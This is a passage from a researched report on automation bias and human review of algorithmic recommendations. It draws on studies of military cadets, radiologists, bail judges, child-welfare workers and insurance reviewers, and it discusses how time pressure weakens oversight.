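A later regression in the same paper puts the rates of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. These rates are higher than the earlier ones because the regression covers only the 870 trials, from both groups together, in which the advice was wrong. The earlier 3.9% for cadets represents 20 errors in 516 trials, many of which offered correct advice, so nobody could make this error in them. Roughly half of the advice was wrong, so leaving out the rest about doubles both rates. The regression also adjusts for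 age, sex, practice scores and respondents' knowledge and views of AI. Its 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians, do not overlap.

These figures may understate the gap between cadets and civilians. Respondents counted as following wrong advice only if they switched to it, which they could do only if their first answer was right. If first answers were right as often as they were during practice (77% of the time for cadets and 52% for civilians), then wrong advice misled about 11% of the cadets who started out right and about 35% of the civilians who did.

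The similar rates of rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who did not switch after correct advice as having rejected it, which appears to include people whose first answer was already right. They acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer. Cadets probably needed correcting less often than civilians, so the groups could have differed in how they treated advice that would have helped them, even though their overall rates were similar.

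Rejecting good information can be as deadly as accepting bad information. The researchers cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after overriding the ship's combat system, which had identified the aircraft correctly.

### Did West Point's training make the difference?

West Point's training is a plausible explanation for the cadets' lower error rate. All cadets learn about military technology and decision-making, and the academy teaches them to work with AI. The best evidence that this training matters is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested, while civilians hardly distinguished between well-tested and untested advisers. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made little difference to the cadets. They gave weight to advice according to the evidence that it was reliable,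 which is close to what an instructor would hope for.

But the difference in skill is a serious problem for this explanation. There were two possible answers, so random guessing would get 50% right, and the civilians got 52% in practice. A person who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to accept advice from a system she believes experts have tested. Some of what the researchers counted as automation bias may have been a reasonable response to not knowing the answer.

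The gap between cadets and civilians remains after the regression adjusts for practice scores, which is some evidence that something beyond skill contributes to it. But five practice rounds are a crude test of skill, since a person guessing at random has about a 19% chance of getting at least four right. Adjusting for these scores probably removes only part of the difference in ability.

Knowledge of AI doesn't obviously explain the gap either. The cadets scored about twice as high as the civilians on an index of AI knowledge, but an overall measure of AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn's earlier, larger survey found a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. If automation bias first rises and then falls as people learn about AI, a regression that tests only for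 a steady rise or fall could miss it.

The two surveys also took place three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its wings doesn't depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably not changed much. The first point is right, but the experiment also measured willingness to believe a machine. By 2025 many students had seen a chatbot confidently give a false answer, and civilians surveyed then might have been more suspicious too. The cadets also attended an American academy, while the civilians lived in nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for nationality.

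Cadets were less willing to change their minds in general, changing 14% of their answers across all the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for civilians. They were about as reluctant to change an answer on a human analyst's advice as on a machine's, so they may not be especially resistant to machines. An officer who sticks to her own view will reject a lot of bad advice, but whether that is good judgement depends on how often her first answer was right.

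The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, because respondents could reconsider an answer only after receiving advice. The students in Skitka's study followed fewer wrong instructions once they knew about automation bias, but they missed just as many events that the aid did not flag. A cadet who can reject a false identification might still overlook an aircraft that the system never flagged.

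Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". He thinks the results show what more training could achieve. The results are encouraging on that point, but the researchers did not compare cadets with and without the training, so they can't tell which part of a cadet's education helped, or whether the academy admitted people who were already harder to mislead.

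### When trainee officers ignored the machine

Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) expected AI to influence trainee officers but found no clear sign that it did. Their study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, tested 81 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played a gunner protecting colleagues by remote control from 500 metres away. In clips of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared near the colleagues and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The trainee could click to shoot or let the clip finish. The orders allowed shooting only after positive identification of hostile intent.

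Some clips had labels imitating those of vision AI, software that detects and names objects on a screen. Of all the clips, a third had correct labels, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none. In the first round, the labels had no significant effect on how often the 54 trainees decided correctly. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred them for another 27 trainees. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

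The trainees' independence did not always lead to good decisions. In one series, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. The researchers used a model to estimate how often trainees decided correctly about a stranger in military clothing who was incorrectly labelled in the clearer clips. The estimate was 94% if he carried a rifle but only 32% if he carried that camera, meaning that trainees shot him about two thirds of the time. Correct labels made no significant difference, although trusting one could have kept a trainee from killing somebody. Most trainees were confident in their decisions even when they were wrong.

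The trainees had good reason to distrust the AI's labels, which were wrong as often as they were right. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after seeing its first mistake. The clips were also slow enough that some trainees felt no urgency. The experiments had so few participants that they could have missed a moderate effect, and they included no civilians for comparison. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues caution against hastily concluding that such tools will have no effect in real battles. They conclude more narrowly that both enthusiasts and critics of military AI had assumed soldiers would pay attention to it.

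Real systems are likely to be more persuasive than these labels. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A trainee who easily ignores labels that are wrong half the time may be much less careful after a month with a system that is wrong once a week.

Surveys have also examined how officers and cadets regard AI. Paul Lushenko has studied the attitudes of American cadets, with Robert Sparrow, and has run a survey experiment on trust in AI within the US military. Kahn and colleagues summarize this research as showing that some participants trust AI in theory but hold a "conservative understanding" of how the military should use and oversee it. The West Point cadets had similar views. They were more likely than the civilians to see beneficial uses for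 AI, but they tended to disagree that it is more accurate than humans, while the civilians tended to agree. These attitudes are sensible, but they may not predict how people act, since the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also gave sensible answers on their questionnaire.

### Radiologists and other doctors

Researchers can use medical experiments to compare people within the same profession. Junior and senior radiologists owe their patients the same duties, so if the senior ones resist bad advice much better, the reason is probably something they have learned since qualifying.

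The best-known example is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one was on a standard scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

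| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The moderately experienced radiologists did only slightly better than the beginners. Suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time are much less accurate than a hospital would accept in a real product, so these figures are better evidence of how strongly a suggestion can influence a radiologist than of how often it would harm patients.

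In a more recent experiment, wrong AI advice did not appear to affect very experienced radiologists. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues' (2025) *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. They read every scan both with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the AI had marked something harmless. Inexperienced readers were certain that these harmless spots were normal in 63% of their readings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 60% to 47%, a drop that was not statistically significant, while the figure for very experienced readers was 63% both times.

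Each group had only three people, so one unusual radiologist could have changed the result. But the inexperienced readers also gained the most from the AI, which raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* likewise concludes from several studies that alerts help junior doctors most when correct and can harm them most when incorrect. Senior doctors also benefited in that paper's own study of collapsed lungs, where emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI assistance.

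The damage done by wrong advice varies greatly between studies. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, an experiment on reading X-rays, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI that was wrong in only 120 of them. Pathologists made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error in 12 of those 120 cases, a far lower rate than that at which Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong suggestions. Another pathology paper, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), cites a theory that people with little experience of a task are more prone to over-rely on automation, and notes empirical support for it.

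Doctors' tendency to follow bad advice may have little to do with machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice but the researchers attributed some of it to an AI. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether they believed it came from a person or an AI. The West Point cadets also treated human and machine advisers much alike. If people respond mostly to the advice rather than its source, teaching professionals to distrust AI in particular could leave them just as willing to believe a confident colleague.

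The same doctors, with the same duty to their patients, can be much better or worse at resisting wrong advice depending on how it is presented. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's help, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a source that seemed to support it, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. Supporting sources also made them more willing to accept correct advice (77% against 34%), so asking for evidence was a reasonable habit that sometimes misled them. The wrong answers with plausible sources may also have been subtler, which would explain part of the difference in resistance.

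Advice can also make a doctor more confident without making her look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reconsidered mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A hospital that counted only changed ratings would miss this kind of reliance.

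### Skill, knowledge and formation

Skill at the particular task is the best-supported explanation for resisting wrong advice. In the aneurysm experiment, the only readers whose ratings did not shift at all were the very experienced group, who were certified specialists in neuroradiology. The moderately experienced readers were fully qualified radiologists but did not have that certification. Both groups had medical training and years of professional practice, so the obvious difference is that the specialists knew more about blood vessels in the brain. Years of practice can also deepen a doctor's sense of duty, so experience is not a pure measure of skill, but a stronger sense of duty is unlikely to be what lets someone recognise a harmless loop in an artery.

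The evidence that knowledge of AI helps people catch wrong advice is weaker. Telling students about automation bias helped them reject wrong instructions, and the cadets considered how well tested an adviser was. But general knowledge and experience of AI did not predict errors in the West Point study, and the pilots already knew to confirm a fire warning. Knowing how a particular system fails is probably more useful than knowing about AI in general.

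Professional formation may explain some of the remaining difference, but none of these experiments isolates its effect. To test it, researchers could train civilians to identify aircraft as accurately as cadets, teach both groups the same facts about the AI, and then give them wrong advice. If the cadets still resisted the advice better, formation would be a more likely explanation, although researchers would also have to rule out differences in who applies to a military academy.

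Formation and skill may also help in different ways. A sense of duty can make someone check a recommendation when nobody is watching. The findings on internalised accountability suggest this, though they are only correlations. Skill determines whether they recognise the mistake once they look. The physician at the insurer may care enough about the man to spend twenty minutes on his file. But if she trained as a dermatologist and has never worked in rehabilitation, she could read the physiotherapist's note about the stairs and still think Friday sounds reasonable.

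## When professionals overrule the system, are the decisions better or fairer?

The experiments on machine advice mostly measured how people responded to wrong advice. In ordinary work nobody knows beforehand which advice is wrong, so a reviewer who overrides more often will reject good recommendations along with bad ones. Suppose two of the physician's forty recommendations are wrong and she overrides four. Even if those four include both wrong ones, she corrects two errors and adds two. If she picks the four at random, she will probably correct none and add four.

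Whether overriding helps on balance therefore depends on how well people choose which decisions to override. Researchers have studied this among recruiters, bail judges, child-welfare workers and university admissions officers. All the systems in these studies predate 2025, and most computed a score from a fixed list of facts. The results are out of date as evidence about the systems, but they are still useful evidence about how people use discretion.

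### Why simple formulas are hard to beat

The American psychologist Paul Meehl set out the sceptical case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinicians, who weighed information about a person in their heads, with formulas, which combined it by a fixed rule. The predictions covered questions such as who would break parole or do well in training. In all but one study, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. Later researchers found much the same in many other fields.

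The formulas were usually simple. Their main advantage was that they gave the same answer whenever the facts were the same, while a person's answer may depend on how tired she is or what happened in the previous case. Experts also disagree with one another. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants or keep them in jail before trial. People arrested at about the same time were assigned to judges almost at random, yet some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%.

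Meehl did allow for exceptions. A formula might give a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. The stairs in the physician's case could be such a fact. But people tend to see exceptions too often, and most unusual details about a case don't change the outcome much.

One compromise is to show the expert the formula's answer and let her adjust it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises earlier research on this as disappointing, because people who see a model's predictions may do better than they did alone but still tend to do worse than the model.

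### Overrides that made decisions worse

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2015), Hoffman, Kahn and Li followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online questionnaire rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred. The firms cared a lot about how long people stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days, several weeks of which were paid training.

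Introducing the test lengthened job tenures by about 25%, even though managers could still overrule it. The researchers then used data on 445 managers and 91,000 hires to count exceptions, such as hiring an applicant rated yellow while one rated green went unhired. Among managers at the same location, those with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people whose tenures were 6–7% shorter.

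If the managers had known something that the test missed, the people they hired against its advice should have stayed longer than the higher-rated applicants they passed over. Hoffman and colleagues could compare the two groups because the same firms hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and yellows stayed about 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed only 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could have been chance. Managers also did not seem to be giving up tenure for productivity, since exceptions did not noticeably raise output per hour at the firms that recorded it.

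The study's main weakness is that the researchers couldn't see job offers. A manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would appear to have ignored the test. But the result held when they looked only at applicant pools with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this is less likely. A bigger limit for this report is that these managers don't represent professionals well. They filled simple jobs and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that a manager's own impressions may be more useful in skilled work.

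The bail judges are a better test. The law required them to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) low, and barred them from pursuing other aims. They received a report on each defendant with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. Across 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

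It is hard to measure whether these overrides helped because a defendant in jail cannot miss court, so nobody finds out what he would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues got around this by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. The most lenient judges released almost everybody, and the researchers used their results to help estimate how the people whom stricter judges detained would have behaved. For a judge who released, say, 80% of defendants, they could then estimate how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 80% to release. Keeping the release rate the same avoided penalising a judge merely for being lenient.

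About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher, an increase of 15%. An estimated 69% of judges would have done better if they had chosen at random whom to release, though that figure is imprecise. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences or weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so the judges do not seem to have been accepting more minor misconduct to prevent serious misconduct.

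Among the defendants the judges released, 15.9% missed court or faced a new arrest. The researchers estimate that this rate would have been only 14.7% if the judges had released everyone, which shows that the judges were bad at choosing whom to detain. Detention still reduced the total amount of misconduct. Because the judges released only 83% of defendants, about 13 in every 100 defendants missed court or faced a new arrest, compared with an estimated total of nearly 15 if all had been released.

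Doctors' departures from guidelines also have a mixed record. Angelova and colleagues cite research by Abaluck and others on atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, which found that measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment did not justify most departures. They also cite a study by Finkelstein and others showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they know more. This suggests that doctors believe in some of their exceptions, but it does not show that the exceptions work.

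### What the better judges knew and did

The remaining 10% of judges appeared to beat the algorithm. That share has a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or above 20%. Judges did differ in skill, however, because a judge's results in the first half of her cases predicted her results in the second half.

Angelova and colleagues separated judges with at least a 90% probability of underperforming the algorithm (the weaker group) from the rest (the stronger group) to see what distinguished the better judges. Misconduct was 1.5 percentage points lower than under the algorithm in the stronger group and 3.5 percentage points higher in the weaker group. Years of experience, a law degree and a past career as a prosecutor did not significantly predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in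 the stronger group. With only 62 judges, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from legal training, but they found no sign of a large one.

The stronger judges overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did and treated the facts it used in much the same way. The researchers showed this by building models that predicted each group's decisions from those facts alone. Both models performed only slightly worse than the algorithm. The stronger judges did better than the model of their own decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. So the weaker judges would have made better decisions by applying their usual standards mechanically instead of adjusting them case by case.

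The additions came from information the algorithm did not use. Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more willing to release people with warning signs that did predict it, such as a pretrial officer's note that the defendant was a threat to others. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the weaker ones to race.

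The stronger judges were also less likely to require money bail from the people they released and more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with a victim. Some of their success may therefore come from these conditions rather than from better prediction. If supervision keeps people out of trouble, a judge who orders it will see less misconduct even if she is no better at predicting who is dangerous. The public benefits either way, but a company that uses similar results to find better forecasters among its reviewers could choose people who are no better at prediction.

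Third, the stronger judges were steadier. Occasionally, a defendant who had been released before trial was arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime. The judge who then handled that defendant's case had usually not released him, and the arrest was almost no evidence about the next defendant. Even so, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rates barely changed.

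Public scrutiny doesn't seem to produce this steadiness. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same researchers, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 40% in borderline cases, apparently because it partly shielded judges from blame if the defendant went on to commit a crime. In both cases, the judge's exposure to blame seems to have changed the decision, although the defendant was no more or less dangerous.

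### Checking a score against the records

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better, and a technical fault made it possible to see how. The workers answer a hotline and decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on government records. The highest-risk families got a "mandatory" flag, and a worker could decline to investigate them only with a supervisor's approval. But the fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, including zeros where a family had a history, so the workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

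De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores that workers saw with the scores the tool would have produced from correct data. Workers investigated 66% of all families with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake. They were rightly less likely to investigate when the flag was a mistake, but they still investigated most of those families.

The workers were much better at noticing when a score was too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose real score was higher and about 30% of the rest. This seems to have been sensible, because social workers who visited the homes opened cases for more than half of the investigated families with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

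The workers were using the score without relying on it completely. If they had ignored the tool and relied on the call, as they always had, the pattern would have been similar, because a worrying family history tends to come with a worrying call. But their behaviour changed once the tool arrived. They investigated 71% of the families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, up from 58% of comparable families before, while the overall share investigated stayed at about 45%.

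De-Arteaga and colleagues think several things helped. The workers had heard the call, which the tool had not used. They could also open the original records and see a history that the tool had counted as zero. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed, and a worker hired later might not have the same skill. The researchers couldn't test these explanations separately because the fault was accidental.

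The kind of error also matters. Someone can look up a present fact, such as a missing family history, but a bail judge who doubts a forecast about next month has nothing to check. This may largely explain why the hotline workers' overrides look so much better than the judges'. It also suggests that the insurer's physician is more useful when she checks whether the software has the right walking test than when she tries to improve on its forecast of an average recovery.

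The best evidence that people can use a score well comes from a randomised trial in another American county, with a sample of 4,681. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-welfare teams access to a similar tool for a random selection of reported families. The teams could choose whether to consult it, and they kept full authority over whom to investigate. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

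The teams didn't get this result by following the score. They investigated more of the children who later turned out to have been harmed, but no more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on recent changes. A family with a bad record might now have a stable home, or one with a short record might have a dangerous new boyfriend in it. The score predicted whether the authorities would eventually remove a child, but the teams also had to consider whether a visit would help.

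The trial compared teams with the tool to teams without it. No group let the algorithm decide alone, since that would have been legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool would have beaten the algorithm. This is plausible, but it rests on modelling rather than on the random assignment. The conditions were also unusually good. About five people discussed each family together, whereas the physician at the insurer works alone. The teams had information the tool lacked and understood what the score was based on.

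### Accurate decisions and fair ones

So far "better" has mostly meant fewer bad outcomes, but a professional may also override a correct prediction because acting on it would be unjust. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Stevenson and Doleac on felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth does predict reoffending, but many people think it also makes an offender less blameworthy. A judge who gives a nineteen-year-old a shorter sentence for that reason has not made a forecasting error, and counting later arrests can't show whether she was right.

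Discretion can also make decisions less fair. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite Albright's research in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention. In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers narrowed the gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children. Lee and colleagues summarise a study by Cheng and others in which the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points, and the workers reduced it to 9. Whether the smaller gap is fairer depends on which children the workers stopped investigating and whether those children were safe.

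Angelova and colleagues used a more demanding measure, comparing white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. Only about a third of the judges treated these groups more equally than the algorithm did. More accurate judges also tended to be fairer, which would make sense if inaccuracy and unfairness both come from giving weight to irrelevant factors. After the unrelated violent arrests, release rates across all the judges fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

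Accuracy and fairness conflicted in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a job or a loan.

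The applicants were real people. Earlier that year, 528 members of the public had done timed sums and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they hired had done more sums or the person they lent to had repaid more.

The researchers had trained two kinds of AI on the applicants' results. The "generic" AI used all six facts and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which made it less accurate (about 85% in the researchers' checks, against 91% for the generic AI). Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The researchers told the last group plainly that relying on the AI's advice might lead them to discriminate.

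The warning made no measurable difference. Professionals gave the discriminatory advice as much weight as the fair advice, but gave neither much. They picked the AI's favoured applicant only about 55% of the time even when it rated that applicant well above the other. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, whether it was fair or discriminatory. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

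The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also shifted choices against Italians, while the fair AI did not remove the existing nationality bias. The professionals' own preferences mattered as much with an AI as without one. Human review therefore served employers badly, because the professionals lost money by rejecting advice and were still influenced enough by it to discriminate.

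The researchers also interviewed 13 participants, who saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their idea of fairness, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system, and complained that they rarely found out whether decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers can't represent all 1,411 participants, and the experiment paid for performance but not for fairness, though real employers often do the same. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

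This is a problem for the idea that professional values will check a biased system. The participants had professional jobs, and nearly all had been to university, but hiring and lending have no enforceable duty to applicants like the one doctors have to patients. A rejected loan applicant is not the loan officer's client. If nobody has a duty to the applicant, the person reviewing the AI has little reason to resist it on the applicant's behalf.

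### When there is no right answer

University admissions decisions are even harder to assess, because a selective university chooses a whole class and no later result proves it should have taken someone else. Lee and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether an applicant's outcome depends on which of two equally reasonable scores an admissions officer happens to see.

The experiment took place at a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, with 19,545 applications. Two models predicted each applicant's chance of admission and converted it into a score from 1 to 10. The only difference between the models was that one was trained on one earlier year of applications and the other on two. They were about equally accurate, yet they gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each applicant, the researchers chose at random which model's score the admissions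 officers saw. Nobody told the officers how uncertain a score was or when the other model had given a different one.

When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect did not grow consistently as the gap between the scores widened. The officers also read essays and recommendation letters, and the university had presented the score as a rough guide to where to look first and never used it as a cut-off.

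Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a rise of one point would still improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The experiment is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the number, but weaker evidence that the choice of model harmed no one.

The experiment also doesn't show that the officers used good judgement. They may have sensibly discounted small differences between scores, or they may have paid little attention to the scores at all. An officer who ignores every score won't be misled by an arbitrary one, but won't benefit from a good one either. The experiment did not test whether officers should see how far the models disagree.

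### When discretion is worth keeping

Reviewers are most likely to correct errors when they know a relevant fact that the system lacks, or can check its inputs against the original records. They are most likely to add errors when they react to a vivid detail that predicts little, or try to predict better than a formula in a routine case. Much of the information that older scores lacked was written down, for example in a pretrial officer's notes or the record of a call. A current AI model can read such notes, so reviewers can no longer count on having information that the system lacks, though they can still look for facts that aren't in the records, for example by phoning a clinic.

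Employers can't tell who overrides well just by counting overrides. Recruiters who made more exceptions got worse results, but the stronger and weaker judges overrode equally often. The insurer would have to track what happened to patients, and it would face the same difficulty as the researchers who studied bail. If the physician keeps the man in the clinic, nobody learns whether he would have fallen at home, so she could be wrong for years and believe that experience had improved her judgment. One way to check would be for the insurer to assign similar cases to its physicians at random and compare their patients' results.

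Fairness needs to be checked separately, because a reviewer can be right in every case she changes and still be unfair overall. Suppose the physician has time to read only twelve of her forty files properly, and she picks those with a persuasive letter from a relative. Every extra week she grants may be medically justified, but patients with nobody to write for them still go home on the date the software chose.

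## How does pressure for speed and savings weaken the check?

The physician can read only twelve of her forty files properly because her employer allows four hours for all of them. Nobody has told her to agree with the software, and she still has the formal authority to override it. Pressure for efficiency often makes a reviewer's authority harder to use without formally reducing it.

### Weakening review without abolishing it

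The simplest way to weaken review is to allow less time for each case. If the physician has six minutes, she can read a summary and perhaps the physiotherapist's latest note, but if she has ten seconds, she can only check that the name on the screen matches the name on the file.

A longer queue weakens the check even if the time for each case stays the same. With eighty cases in eight hours, the physician would still have six minutes for each, but she would judge the last ones after seven hours of similar files. Patients in a queue also compete for her attention, so a conscientious physician may hurry for the sake of those still waiting.

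An employer can also set a target for how rarely reviewers should override the software, as some American health insurers have reportedly done. Suppose the limit is 2% of cases and the software is wrong in 3%. Out of 1,000 cases, even a perfect reviewer could correct only 20 of the 30 errors, and she would probably save her overrides for the patients whose families are most likely to complain. Such targets can be reasonable, since the recruiters who made the most exceptions to a hiring test got worse results, but a cap limits good overrides as well as bad ones.

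The insurer's form adds to the pressure because physicians must give a written reason only when they disagree with a recommendation. If writing one takes nine minutes, each override uses up the time for one and a half other patients. Employers have good reason to want a record of unusual decisions, but a physician can approve forty files unread without leaving any trace of it, and overriding four recommendations gives her supervisor four documents to criticise.

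Software may also choose which cases a person sees. TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* reports that UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna all maintain that AI does not deny care. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for doctors and hospitals, calls this technically true. She says the software approves straightforward requests automatically and sends the others to a clinician, so it "determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway". She also says that physicians no longer check a random sample of the automatic approvals. Sutter is not neutral, since her company works for the people whose requests insurers turn down. But whatever anyone's motives, a physician who sees only flagged requests has no ordinary ones to compare them with, and may come to think that most requests are doubtful.

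Automatic approval helps patients who get their treatment sooner. Automatic routing is more dangerous when the cases that skip human review include decisions against people. Suppose software ends 800 of 1,000 patients' stays without review because it assigns those decisions high confidence, and six of them are wrong. A reviewer who sees only the other 200 cases cannot catch those six errors, however careful she is.

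Cutting review staff creates several of these pressures at once. If the insurer halves the number of physicians and keeps the same caseload, each case gets half the time. The remaining physicians also lose colleagues they could have asked, such as the one who used to work in rehabilitation and would have known what three flights of stairs mean for a patient.

In armed forces, the same pressure is usually to keep up the pace of operations. In the student opinion article *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) argues that the people who approved a strike on a school during the air campaign against Iran failed to notice that their intelligence was out of date while working at a pace that targeting software is meant to make possible.

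### What it costs to catch one more error

An example with invented numbers shows why cutting review is tempting. An insurer's software makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and 3% of them are wrong. If physicians spend five minutes on each recommendation, they catch 60% of the errors, and the reviews take about 83 hours of work a day. If they spend ten seconds on each, they catch 10%, and the reviews take less than three hours. The insurer then improves the software until only 0.3% are wrong.

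| | 3% wrong | 0.3% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations a day | 30 | 3 |
| Caught with five minutes each | 18 | 1.8 |
| Caught with ten seconds each | 3 | 0.3 |
| Extra errors caught by the longer review | 15 | 1.5 |
| Extra staff hours | 81 | 81 |
| Staff hours per extra error caught | 5.4 | 54 |

After the software improves, the longer review takes just as long, but there are fewer errors to find, so catching each one takes ten times as long. A doctor could see about 160 patients in those 54 hours, at twenty minutes each. Cutting review may therefore be the right decision rather than a careless one.

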